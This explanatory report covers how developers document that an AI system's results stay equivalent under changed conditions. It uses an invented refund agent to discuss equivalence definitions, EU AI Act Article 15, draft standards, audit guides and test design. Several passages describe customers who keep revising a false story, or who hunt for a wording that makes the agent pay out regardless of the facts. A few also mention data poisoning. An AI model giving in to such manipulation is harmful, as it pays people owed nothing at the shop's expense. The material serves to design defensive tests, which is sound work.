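# Documenting that an AI system gives equivalent results when operating conditions or interacting agents change

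## What "equivalent results" means for an AI system

Robustness documentation is the evidence a developer collects to show that an AI system's results stay equivalent when its operating conditions change, or when the people and other AI systems around it behave differently from those in the test. It is needed because a developer tests a system in one setting, while customers, staff and other software use it in many. Auditors and buyers did not run the tests, so they have to judge from the record whether the test results are still informative about the system in use.

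Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, a language model with access to the shop's order database and payment system, to decide refund requests. The shop gives refunds for 30 days after purchase. Before release, the developer runs the agent on 200 test requests. It decides 180 of them correctly, which the shop accepts (all figures for this agent are invented). The shop then moves to a new database that writes dates month first instead of day first. Also, a customer whose parcel arrived on time starts telling the agent that it never came, changing the story after each refusal.

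The date format can change whether the agent grants a refund. An agent that still assumes day-first dates reads 04/03/2026, the date of a purchase made on 3 April, as 4 March. If the customer asks for a refund on 10 April, seven days after buying, the agent counts 37 days and refuses. If the purchase was made on 4 March, the agent counts seven days instead of 37 and grants the refund. Dates after the twelfth of a month can't be misread this way, so the agent handles more than half of all requests as before, and nobody may notice the problem for weeks. What would the developer have to show about the database or the liar before claiming that the agent still works as tested?

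### Where the demand comes from

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the European Commission set up in 2018, brought this demand into European policy. Its guidelines of April 2019 named seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including technical robustness and safety. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises this requirement as a need for systems that are resilient, secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the group's questionnaire for developers, repeats the demand for reliability. It says that systems should "behave reliably and as intended" under "potential changes in their operating environment" and among other agents, "human or artificial", who may interact with the system "in an adversarial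 manner".

So one requirement covers both the new database and the lying customer, but it does not contain the word "equivalent" or a numerical threshold. The questions that follow it are about process: whether the developer tested which contexts and conditions affect reproducibility, documented the testing, and has a mechanism for deciding when a change to the system merits a new review. The shop's developer could truthfully answer yes to every question and still not know how many refunds would be wrong because of the new date format. The group meant the list for self-assessment, and its members explicitly do not guarantee that a system assessed with it is trustworthy. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) page. Both the list and the EU AI Act,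 which later made robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems, leave the measurement to others.

### Five meanings of "equivalent"

Under the strictest reading, results are equivalent only if the same request produces the same actions and the same reply, character for character. A short program can check this, but language-model agents seldom pass because they tend to word a reply differently each time. The check has to compare actions as well as text, because an agent may reply "Your request is complete" in two runs but pay out €40 in one and €400 in the other.

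Having the same meaning is a looser standard than having identical wording. "We have refunded €40, please allow five working days" and "Your €40 should reach you within five working days" are worded differently but tell the customer the same thing. A person or another model has to judge whether two outputs mean the same thing, and either can make mistakes.

Two responses count as the same decision if the agent did the same thing with the request (approved it, refused it or passed it to a member of staff) and for the same amount, regardless of wording. Responses can match in this way without having the same meaning. Suppose the agent refuses a request under both date formats, once because the 30 days are over and once because the item was on sale. The shop's accounts are the same either way, but a customer who wants to appeal has to contest a different reason in each case.

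Comparing success rates shows whether the system succeeds equally often, while comparing error distributions shows whether its failures consist of the same kinds of mistake in the same proportions. The invented results below show how much the findings of these two comparisons can differ.

| Result on 200 test requests (invented) | Day-first dates | Month-first dates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 180 | 180 |
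| Valid claims refused | 10 | 18 |
| Invalid claims approved | 10 | 2 |

The success rate is 90% in both columns, but more of the mistakes now hurt customers rather than the shop. Customers lose out in 18 cases instead of 10. Equal totals can also hide changes in individual cases. If 12 requests the agent used to get right now go wrong, and 12 it used to get wrong now come out right, the success rate stays the same despite 24 outcome flips (test cases that succeed in one run and fail in another). Comparing only the share of each type of error can also mislead, because 20 wrongful refusals and 20 wrongful approvals have the same even split as 10 and 10 but do twice the damage.

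As long as the right answers stay the same, identical output (including actions) guarantees the other four kinds of equivalence, and the same decision on every request guarantees the same success rate and the same errors. The reverse is not true in either case. A developer who reports only an unchanged success rate has therefore made a weaker claim, which does not establish that each customer would get the same result. Requiring identical output, however, counts every harmless rewording as a failure. The developer separately chooses, before testing, how large a difference to tolerate, which is called the equivalence margin.

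ISO/IEC 24029-3, a December 2025 draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization on statistical methods for assessing neural networks, makes some of the same distinctions. It defines stability as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input" (ISO, 2025). A perturbation is an alteration of the input, such as a typing error or a changed date format. This is the identical-output reading, with the useful addition that the developer must specify the alterations. The draft also has a looser property, sensitivity, which allows outputs to change within a certain neighbourhood, and a still looser one, robustness, which requires only that performance be maintained. "Invariant output" still leaves open which parts of the output must stay the same. An image classifier outputs a label, so it is easy to tell whether two outputs match.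 The refund agent produces a text, a decision and a payment, and its decisions may be stable while its texts vary from run to run.

### The vocabulary, and where it diverges

The reference condition is the fixed, fully described setting that the developer compares all other results with. For the refund agent, it is the old database, one stated version of the agent and a set of honest requests. A changed condition differs from the reference condition in one or more named respects. The operating domain is the range of inputs, settings and users for which the developer claims the system works. ISO distinguishes robustness inside this domain from robustness outside it, and gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise is a difficulty inside its domain, while Austrian German is outside it. A developer who tests the recogniser on Austrian speakers is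 not claiming that it works for them, but the results help a buyer in Vienna know what to expect.

Robustness, in the sense most useful for a record, is the ability to keep a stated level of performance when conditions change. ISO's broader definition requires performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could establish. Machine learning researchers mostly use the word more narrowly, and in different senses. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) found that work on computer vision alone applies it to accuracy on held-out test data, generalisation across domains, performance on corrupted images and resistance to attack. In text classification, one group of researchers measures how far word substitutions can go before the prediction changes. Tamponi and colleagues propose asking of every claim what has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which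 changes it has to withstand ("robustness to what"). For example, "the refund agent is robust" could be replaced with "the refund agent's decisions stay the same when the database writes dates month first", which answers both questions and can be tested.

The research usage fits agents even less well. Radanliev, Santos and Maple, in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, note that adversarial robustness commonly concerns altered inputs to a static model, and they extend it to systems whose decisions affect the inputs they receive next. The lying customer is an example, because each refusal shapes the customer's next message. ISO's draft includes a related property, reachability, which is whether an agent can end up in a given set of states through a coherent sequence of steps. For the shop, the state to avoid is a payment for a parcel that arrived,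 and it matters little which message the agent gave in to.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same test is run again with nothing changed. Without measuring it, nobody can tell whether 24 outcome flips come from the new database or would have appeared anyway. Reproducibility is a wider term in the glossary of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, where it means how closely two results agree when they come from the same input and the same described method. That definition includes repeatability, but measurement scientists usually reserve the word for tests repeated by other people with other equipment. *Reliability and reproducibility*, a short guide from the European research project PANELFIT, points out that a faulty result is harder to explain if nobody can reproduce it.

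Definitions of reliability differ the most. For the expert group, a reliable system behaves as expected, even on inputs that nobody trained or tested it on. ISO's quality model for AI treats robustness as one part of reliability. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency AESIA, describes reliability in statistical terms, as consistency between earlier and later estimates. The guide also uses "stability" for the degree to which output may change in a controlled way, whereas ISO's draft allows no change. A supplier could therefore call the refund agent stable under the Spanish guide but not under the ISO definition, based on the same test results. It is safest to write out the definition next to the claim.

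The expert group defines resilience as "robustness when facing changes", which makes it a near synonym of robustness. Engineers often use the word to mean recovery. Suppose the refund agent misreads dates for an hour, detects the problem, hands the affected requests to staff and then resumes. Many engineers would call it resilient, even though it was not robust during that hour.

### Changes that ought to change the result

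Suppose the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14. The agent should now refuse a request made on day 20, which it should have approved before, but its decisions on requests made on day 5 and day 40 should stay the same. An agent that produces identical output before and after this change is ignoring the new policy, yet it would get full marks on a test that rewarded identical output. The new date format should not change any decision, because the purchase still happened on the same day. Before the test, the developer has to decide whether each change affects the facts or rules that determine the right answer.

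The size of a change in input does not determine whether the result should change. Tamponi and colleagues describe the broad intuition behind most definitions as the idea that small changes in input should cause small changes in output, but they find it too abstract to use. In the refund agent's case, "My parcel arrived" and "My parcel never arrived" differ by one word, and that word should often change the decision, while a customer may rewrite a whole paragraph without adding a fact.

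Testers can specify an expected direction of change as well as expected sameness. In one example from the ISO draft, the tester adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and checks that a sentiment-rating system's confidence in "positive" rises, or at least does not fall by more than a set threshold. These tests are easy to run because they compare two outputs, so nobody needs to know the correct answer for either. For the same reason, passing them does not show that the outputs are correct. An agent that refuses every refund request would give the same result under any date format, even when a refund is due. Evidence of sameness therefore needs to be accompanied by evidence that the system gives correct results in the reference condition.

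A third possibility is that the agent recognises dates it cannot interpret and passes the request to a person. This decision differs from the reference result, but ISO accepts such organisational measures as a way to achieve robustness, provided the detection works. It may well be the best outcome for the shop in the first week of the new database. But a developer who counts handovers as successes has to report how many there were, because an agent that hands over every request would also score perfectly.

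### Changes a tester can sample, and adversaries who search

The new database and the lying customer need different tests. Ordinary changes, like the new database, don't target the agent's weak points. The developer can test the agent on a sample of 200 real orders in the new format and estimate how it will do on the rest. Statistics can express the uncertainty in that estimate, as long as future orders resemble the sample. An interacting agent is any person or AI system whose messages or actions reach the system while it works. It may be careless or indifferent to the system's weak points, but a hostile one looks for them.

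Let f(x) be the chance that the agent wrongly pays out on message x. For ordinary use, the relevant measure is the average of f(x) over the messages customers actually send; against an adversary, it is the maximum over all the messages the adversary could send. These can differ greatly. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the refund agent pay regardless of the facts. A random sample of 200 wordings has only a 2% chance of containing it, and honest customers would trigger about one wrongful payment in 10,000 requests, which the shop would hardly notice. But a dishonest customer who finds that wording can use it every time and tell others.

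Security engineers have long distinguished accidental failures from deliberate attacks. Google engineers contrast hardware faults, configuration changes and fishing boats that cut undersea cables with human adversaries who set out to harm the system. Lecture notes from Rutgers University add that an opportunistic attacker who fails moves on to an easier victim, whereas one with a chosen target often uses the failed attempt to plan the next. The shop's customer is the second kind of attacker. AESIA's guide describes a test of a system for detecting false reports, in which the tester replaces 5% of the words in each report at random and checks whether the classification changes. This is a sound way to learn how the system handles accidental variation in wording, but not how it handles words that a liar has chosen deliberately.

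The literature does not make this division cleanly. ISO places adversarial robustness inside the operating domain and lets testers measure it, like other kinds of robustness, as a drop in performance, in this case on inputs designed to deceive the network. The resulting number is easy to compare between versions. But a fixed set of attacks is only a sample of those already known, and a customer who revises his story after each refusal will soon try something outside that sample.

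Not every system needs both kinds of test. Tamponi and colleagues cite the contrast between a self-driving car, for which protection against attack is crucial, and an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus spreads, for which it may not be. The refund agent pays strangers based on what they write, so its developer has to run both tests, but one supports broader conclusions than the other. If the agent decides 180 of 200 sampled requests correctly, the developer can estimate how it will do on the next thousand. If 500 attempts to cheat it all fail, the developer knows only that those attackers did not succeed with the knowledge and time they had, so the record has to state who they were and what methods they used.

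## What laws, standards and audit guides ask for

In the European Union, the legal duty to make AI systems robust comes mainly from Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Refund decisions are not among these areas, so the shop's agent is probably exempt. If its developer adapted it to decide loan applications for a bank, Article 15 would apply. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name.

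### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires a system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle. The Act does not define "consistently". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) notes that machine learning researchers often use variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to track a metric over time. Low variance could count as consistent performance, though how low would depend on the use.

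Variance does not depend on the order of the results, however. An agent whose monthly success rate runs 92, 91, 90, 89, 88, 87% has the same variance as one whose rate runs 89, 92, 87, 90, 88, 91% (invented figures), but the first declines steadily while the second only fluctuates. A provider who wants to show consistency has to report the results in order as well as their variance.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The choice of metric also affects measured robustness, because researchers usually measure robustness as the gap between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on altered ones. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may therefore look more robust under one metric than under another.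 The refund agent's success rate was the same for both date formats, although the agent refused more valid claims under the new one. Article 13 partly addresses this problem by requiring the instructions to give the tested level of robustness as well, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, which surely include a new date format.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This sounds stricter than the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1. Nolte and colleagues treat paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its specific meaning for robustness. Other articles limit the requirement by allowing the provider to take the system's purpose and the state of the art into account, and by allowing some risk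 to remain if it is acceptable.

The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the refund agent learns from its own past decisions, and customers it wrongly refuses seldom appeal. The wrongful refusals then enter its training data as correct decisions, and it learns to refuse more.

Paragraph 5 concerns "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists attacks such as data poisoning, which plants harmful examples in the training data, and inputs built to deceive the model. Defences must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. According to Nolte and colleagues, the law could not require complete protection because nobody can anticipate every kind of attack and attackers adapt to defences. They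 read this paragraph as slightly more lenient than paragraph 4, because a provider has more control over its own system's errors than over third parties.

All these duties apply to the whole system, which includes the database connection and the user interface as well as the model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and derive the system's overall performance from those results. That would not be enough for the refund agent. The new database writes every date correctly and the model reads day-first dates correctly, so both could pass their own tests. The failure appears only when the developer connects them, so only a test of the whole system would find it.

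### Why hostile agents fall under two paragraphs

Nolte and colleagues assign unintentional causes to paragraph 4 and deliberate ones to paragraph 5, which would put the new database under paragraph 4 and the lying customer under paragraph 5. But they call the split artificial. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts both accidents and attacks as cyberthreats, so the two laws use "cybersecurity" differently, even though a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can serve as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act.

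They trace the split to the drafting history. The expert group's 2019 guidelines placed resilience to attack under technical robustness, and the Commission's 2020 white paper did much the same. The Commission's 2021 legislative proposal moved it under cybersecurity. Recital 27, in the Act's explanatory preamble, still describes resistance to attempts to alter a system's use as technical robustness.

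Evidence about hostile agents can reasonably be filed under both paragraphs. Paragraph 4 mentions interaction with people and other systems, and it does not exclude people who cause errors on purpose. Paragraph 5 covers only unauthorised third parties who exploit a vulnerability. A dishonest customer may not fit that description, because the shop invited him to use the chat. If he falsely claims that a jumper arrived with a hole in it, and the agent cannot check, he has exploited no flaw in the software, since a human clerk might have believed him too. The wrongful refund is still an error that arose from interaction with a person.

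The case of the supposedly undelivered parcel is different. Nolte and colleagues propose identifying vulnerabilities specific to AI by imagining the AI model replaced with one that follows fixed rules and checking whether the weakness would disappear. A rule that checks the courier's tracking record would reject every version of the customer's story, whereas the agent might accept the tenth. This weakness is therefore specific to AI. It falls under paragraph 5 if "unauthorised" includes someone who has permission to use the chat but not to cheat with it, a question a court could decide either way.

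When the interacting agent is another AI system, the provider may not know which paragraph applies. For example, a courier's software agent might report a delivered parcel as lost because of a bug or because an attacker has taken it over. The refund agent receives the same message in both cases, so one test covers both. The provider can record the result once, refer to it under both paragraphs, and judge it by the stricter wording of paragraph 4. This doesn't make the provider answerable for every false report that gets through, because the limits on "as resilient as possible" still apply.

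### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Late standards were one reason for the delay, but the new dates apply even if the standards are not ready, and Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

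A system that reaches the market before the date the Act sets for it generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider of the loan agent would then have to show what the design was on 2 December 2027. To do so, the provider would need a dated description of the system written before Article 15 applied to it.

### Which standards are final

The Act sets out duties but relies on harmonised standards for the tests. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes the reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements (the "presumption of conformity").

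EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the only AI Act standard with this status so far. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that the Commission asked to write the standards, announced its publication on 30 July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported.

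The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption covers Article 17, the duty to run a quality management system. It does not cover Article 15, so a provider could follow EN 18286 fully and still have no result showing what the loan agent does when a database changes.

The standard meant to fill this gap, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, is still a draft. The Serbian standards institute ISS closed its comment period on 6 January 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists a 2026 version as a draft dated January 2027, but the abstract there describes transparency instead of robustness. StandICT.eu's page, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists a separate Part 4 on accuracy. The committee may have redistributed the topics, or a catalogue entry may be wrong. Because the number alone may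 not identify the draft's content, a citation is clearer if it includes the version and date.

The AI cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is also still a draft. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, shows that all the harmonised standards for high-risk systems except EN 18286 were still in development that month. ETSI EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is final and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. A provider can use it to organise its defences, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Final standards are easy to confuse with harmonised ones in counts of published documents. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a fact sheet from Luxembourg, counts 18 published documents from the responsible committee, JTC 21, and 35 in development.

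To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that a standard could skip its formal vote if the preceding consultation had a positive outcome. They described the measure as exceptional and temporary, and said the committee would deal with comments from the consultation in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A standard could therefore take effect before the committee deals with an expert's objection that a robustness test is too weak.

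Outsiders also have trouble finding out how the committee reached its decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration, that the public had no access to JTC 21's agendas and minutes. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and in a later letter called such issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An auditor could learn from the minutes which tests the committee considered and why it rejected some of them.

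### Spain's guide and its limits

Until the standards are finished, providers can use guidance from supervisors. AESIA revised its robustness guide in December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus became law. The guide is not legally binding, and the agency expects prEN 18229-2 to become the basis for assessing robustness. The guide's six-part assessment covers the life cycle, metric selection, validation and verification, efficiency, performance and monitoring.

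To apply them to the refund agent, a developer might decide at which stages of development to test it and choose the number of valid claims it refuses as one metric. She would test the agent on one set of requests and repeat the test on another. Then she would measure its response time and success rate, and keep measuring both after release.

These steps may produce no evidence of robustness. If she runs all the tests on the old database, she learns only that the agent is fast and 90% accurate in the reference condition. To show robustness, she has to compare those results with results from a changed condition. This fits AESIA's stated purpose for robustness, which is to preserve the accuracy from training and testing, especially on new inputs within the system's domain. The guide also has a section on certifying robustness, but how much a certificate shows depends on the test behind it.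 A model licence, for example, sets the terms of use and doesn't measure the model's performance.

In the guide's worked example, the system for detecting false reports, the tester picks equal numbers of true and false reports and alters their wording slightly. This gives her enough of each kind, which matters because AESIA considers it especially serious if the system dismisses a true report. But the overall rate of changed classifications then depends on the equal mix, and it can mislead if the mix in real use is different. Suppose the alterations change the result for 10 of 100 true reports and 2 of 100 false ones (invented figures). The overall rate in the test is 6%. If 95% of the reports in real use are true, the expected rate there is 9.6%, so the provider should publish the rates for true and false reports separately.

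Such tests also support claims only about the inputs tested. In another of the guide's examples, an image classifier must still recognise a car after the tester rotates the picture by five degrees. AESIA acknowledges that this kind of guarantee does not extend to other pictures. Where a provider cannot adequately guarantee robustness, the agency wants the system to be able to stop working in a controlled way.

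### How other frameworks structure the check

Spain's data protection agency, a separate body from AESIA, published audit requirements in 2021 for AI that processes personal data. The requirements list consistency as one control and stability and robustness as another, which discourages an auditor from accepting one good average as evidence of both. The European Data Protection Board's AI auditing checklist (2024) focuses on bias. An auditor who follows it should notice if the refund agent wrongly refuses one group of customers more often than another, but might miss errors caused by a date format if they affect all customers equally.

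Statement 28 in the Australian government's AI technical standard (2025) asks public agencies to test for safety, robustness and reliability. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is open to any organisation, asks users to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far the results hold beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. It lists security and resilience separately, so it also distinguishes ordinary failures from attacks.

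AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, combines questions about process with software that runs tests, including robustness tests. It comes closest to producing comparable numbers. But its designers built the original toolkit for models that classify or predict from tables and images, so it would not have covered a conversation with a customer whose account of events keeps changing.

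| Framework | What it asks for | Who checks | Numerical threshold for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle | Usually the provider, for some systems an outside body | None |
| AESIA's guide | A six-part assessment, from life cycle to monitoring | The provider | No common one; the provider documents its own |
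| Spanish data protection agency | Separate controls for consistency and for stability and robustness | An internal or external auditor | None |
| European Data Protection Board's checklist | Documentation of the system and tests for bias | An auditor | None |
| Australia's Statement 28 | Tests for safety, robustness and reliability | The public agency responsible for the system | None |
| NIST's framework | Evidence of reliability and security, with documented limits | The organisation itself | None |
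| Singapore's AI Verify | Answers about process and results of software tests | The company or a tester it hires | None |

Without a common threshold, one supplier can accept a drop of two percentage points under changed conditions while another accepts a drop of ten, and both can truthfully report that they followed the same framework.

### Should there be common thresholds?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness standards have to depend on context, because the use case, the data and the model determine which changes matter and therefore which tests and metrics are suitable. Rotating a picture is a sensible test for a classifier of car images but has no meaning for the refund agent. The harm from a given drop in performance also varies. If the agent decides 100,000 requests a year, a drop of two percentage points means 2,000 more wrong decisions, most of which the shop can correct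 with a late payment. The same drop in a cancer-screening system could lead to deaths.

One proposal is to set standards in layers. General standards would set common principles and terms, and standards for each domain would identify its risks and suitable practices. Providers could add new methods to a shared repository, so the guidance would go out of date more slowly than a fixed document.

One argument for common thresholds is that a company setting its own limit has a reason to choose a generous one, and if it also picks the metric, it can choose one that makes the result look good. Buyers can't compare suppliers who use different limits, and an auditor has no agreed point at which to fail a system. The presumption of conformity makes the problem more serious, because if a harmonised standard on robustness prescribes a procedure but no minimum result, a provider could follow the procedure,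 record a poor result and still benefit from the presumption.

A provider can easily keep a drop in performance within two percentage points by testing only mild changes, so a common limit also needs common test conditions. Such conditions are feasible for systems that do the same job, such as loan agents for banks, but hardly feasible for all high-risk AI at once. This is a reason to set limits separately for each domain. Whatever the limit, rules could already require all providers to set it before testing, justify it by the harm that a larger drop would cause, and publish the results on every metric they measured.

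## Choosing the conditions, the interacting parties and the permitted difference

Before setting a limit on how far performance may drop, a developer has to write down which system she means, what she measures and what she compares it with. A claim that someone else could test and find false has six parts. For the refund agent, these parts might read as follows (all figures are invented).

| Part of the claim | Entry for the refund agent |
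|---|---|
| System version | Refund agent 2.3, with its language model, instructions and tools as released on 1 June |
| Reference condition | Old order database, day-first dates, messages in English, normal weekday traffic |
| Changed condition | New order database, month-first dates, everything else as before |
| Interacting agents | Honest customers, some of whom make mistakes, send 400 test requests. In 500 separate attempts, a dishonest customer claims a refund for a parcel that arrived |
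| Outcome measured | The share of the 400 requests on which the agent makes the right decision and pays the right amount. Also the number of unauthorised refunds, meaning payments that the shop's own records rule out |
| Equivalence margin | The success rates in the two conditions differ by less than 5 percentage points. The agent makes no unauthorised refunds in either condition |

If the developer left out the reference condition, she could compare the new database with a bad week on the old one.

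Unauthorised refunds need their own limit because the margin of five percentage points equals 20 of the 400 requests, so an agent held only to that margin could make 19 more payments to people who were owed nothing and still pass. The agent is allowed to misjudge sometimes whether a jumper arrived with a hole in it, which lowers its success rate, but it must not pay a claim that the order date shows to be a week late or refund a "lost" parcel that the courier recorded as delivered.

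The developer should also decide the correct answers early. *Statement 26* of the Australian government's AI technical standard tells agencies to design test cases from the requirements before they build the system, and to give testers and developers some independence from each other. At the shop, an experienced member of the refunds staff could write the 400 correct decisions without seeing what the agent does.

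### What may change

The changed condition in the table covers one new database, but the agent will face other changes. ISO's draft describes two ways to find them. The developer can work top-down, breaking the intended use into steps such as the customer's message, the agent's order lookup and the payment. She can also work bottom-up from past problems, such as last year's complaints. Complaints reveal problems that nobody would have thought of, but not those caused by a database the shop hasn't installed yet, so she needs both methods. Under the draft, she records each change's type, how it varies, how strong it can get and why it is on the list.

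| Factor | Reference value | First changed value | Second changed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and language | Clear English | English with typing errors | Spanish |
| Data source | Old database | New database | New database with gaps in the records |
| Tool format | Day-first dates | Month-first dates | Year-first dates |
| Hardware and numerical precision | Chips used in testing | Another maker's chips | Same chips, numbers rounded more coarsely |
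| Load | 10 requests a minute | 100 a minute | 1,000 a minute |
| Model version | Model used in testing | The supplier's next update | A smaller, cheaper model |
| User population | Mostly clothing buyers | Mostly electronics buyers | Mostly business customers |
| Time | Ordinary week | First week of January | Three months after release |

Hardware changes are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. A different chip or compiler may round numbers differently or carry out operations in another order, and even a tiny numerical difference can change which word a language model picks next. AESIA wants the test and live environments to be identical, or to have mechanisms that can make them identical. A developer who achieves this can leave hardware off the list of conditions to test.

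Heavy load can affect decisions as well as speed. *Statement 28* of the Australian standard requires agencies to test response times under various loads. For the refund agent, the developer should also check what happens if the database returns the order record too late, because the agent might decide without it.

The language model inside an agent is a factor because models differ in how they call tools and format their output. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes test methods for AI agents, measures model coverage as the number of models tested divided by the number the agent is meant to support. If the shop wants the option of using any of four models but tests only one, its coverage is 25%.

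A change in who uses the system can lower its success rate even if it handles each kind of request as well as before. Suppose the agent is right on 95% of clothing requests and 80% of electronics requests (invented figures). Its overall success rate falls from 90% when two thirds of requests concern clothing to 85% when two thirds concern electronics, as they might after Christmas, so the claim fails.

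### Who may interfere

"A dishonest customer" is too vague to test. One tester might send a single lie and another might spend a week trying to deceive the agent, and both could report that it resisted. The developer has to specify the customer's goal, knowledge, access and attack budget. The budget is everything the test allows an attacker, so strictly it includes knowledge and access, but these are important enough to list separately.

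In the refund agent's specification, the customer's goal is to get a refund for a parcel that arrived. He knows the published refund policy and whatever the agent tells him but has not seen the agent's instructions. He can write in the chat and attach photographs but can't alter the order database. Each attempt ends after 20 messages or one hour. A former employee who has read the instructions would be a different attacker, and results for the customer would not apply to her.

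Access also depends on how the developer builds the system. *Statement 28* distinguishes attacks before and during training, such as data poisoning, from attacks after training, such as deceptive inputs. If the shop trains its next agent on past chats, every customer in the chat can write training data as well as send deceptive inputs.

The documentation should describe friendly parties too. A bug in the courier's software agent could cause more wrongful refunds in an hour than the lying customer could in a month, because the refund agent gives more weight to the tracking record than to anything a customer types.

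The type of system does not determine which parties matter. Tamponi and colleagues compare two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested one, for kidney cancer, against six attack methods at three strengths each, including attacks with and without knowledge of the model's internals. Researchers trained the other, which detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones, with no attacker.

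### Too many combinations to test

Eight factors with three values each give 3⁸ = 6,561 settings. Deciding 400 requests in each setting, at ten seconds per request, would take the agent about 304 days. Changing one factor at a time takes only 16 settings besides the reference, and it shows which change caused a drop. ISO's draft requires testers to do this where possible, but also to test meaningful combinations. Suppose the agent reads month-first dates correctly in English but treats them as day-first when it writes in Spanish. Tests of single changes would miss this fault because neither the date format nor the language causes it alone.

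Pairwise testing is the usual compromise. The tester draws up a list of settings, called a covering array, in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for conventional software, describes an application that has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, protocol, processor and database. Ten tests cover all the pairs of values. The refund agent has 28 pairs of factors, each with nine combinations of values, which makes 252 pairs of values to cover. Each setting covers 28 of these, so the developer needs at least nine settings, and 15 are enough. At ten seconds per request, testing all 15 settings takes less than 17 hours.

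The method assumes that one or two factors are enough to trigger most failures. In a NASA database that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, single values triggered 67% of the failures. Pairs brought the total to 93%, and combinations of three to 98%. Even so, Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. The refund agent has 1,512 combinations of three values from different factors. Fifteen settings can cover at most 840 of them, which leaves at least 672 untested. Covering all 1,512 would take roughly three times as many settings, because the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of factors, v the number of values per factor and t the number of factors combined.

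AI systems may fit this pattern less well. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four models questions about pictures. They altered the pictures in 20 ways and the questions in 20 ways (five kinds of change at four strengths), then tried all 400 combinations. For two of the models, both from the Qwen family, 26% to 29% of the questions that had passed every single-change test failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the answers to those combinations were failures, so an average would have hidden the problem. The share of affected questions is high partly because each question had 400 chances to fail, but chance alone doesn't explain it, since about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang repeated them.

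Pairwise arrays of 25 combinations found only 53% to 57% of the affected questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% to 68% with the same number of tests, and testing first where other models had failed found about 80%. The models were small and answered questions about images, so these percentages are weak evidence about the refund agent. But its developer could similarly begin with the combinations that caused the previous version to fail.

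"Full pairwise coverage" also means little without the list of factors. Wan and Wang needed only 25 of the 400 combinations to cover all pairs because they counted the kind of change and its strength as separate factors. If they had treated the altered picture as one factor and the altered question as another, they would have needed all 400.

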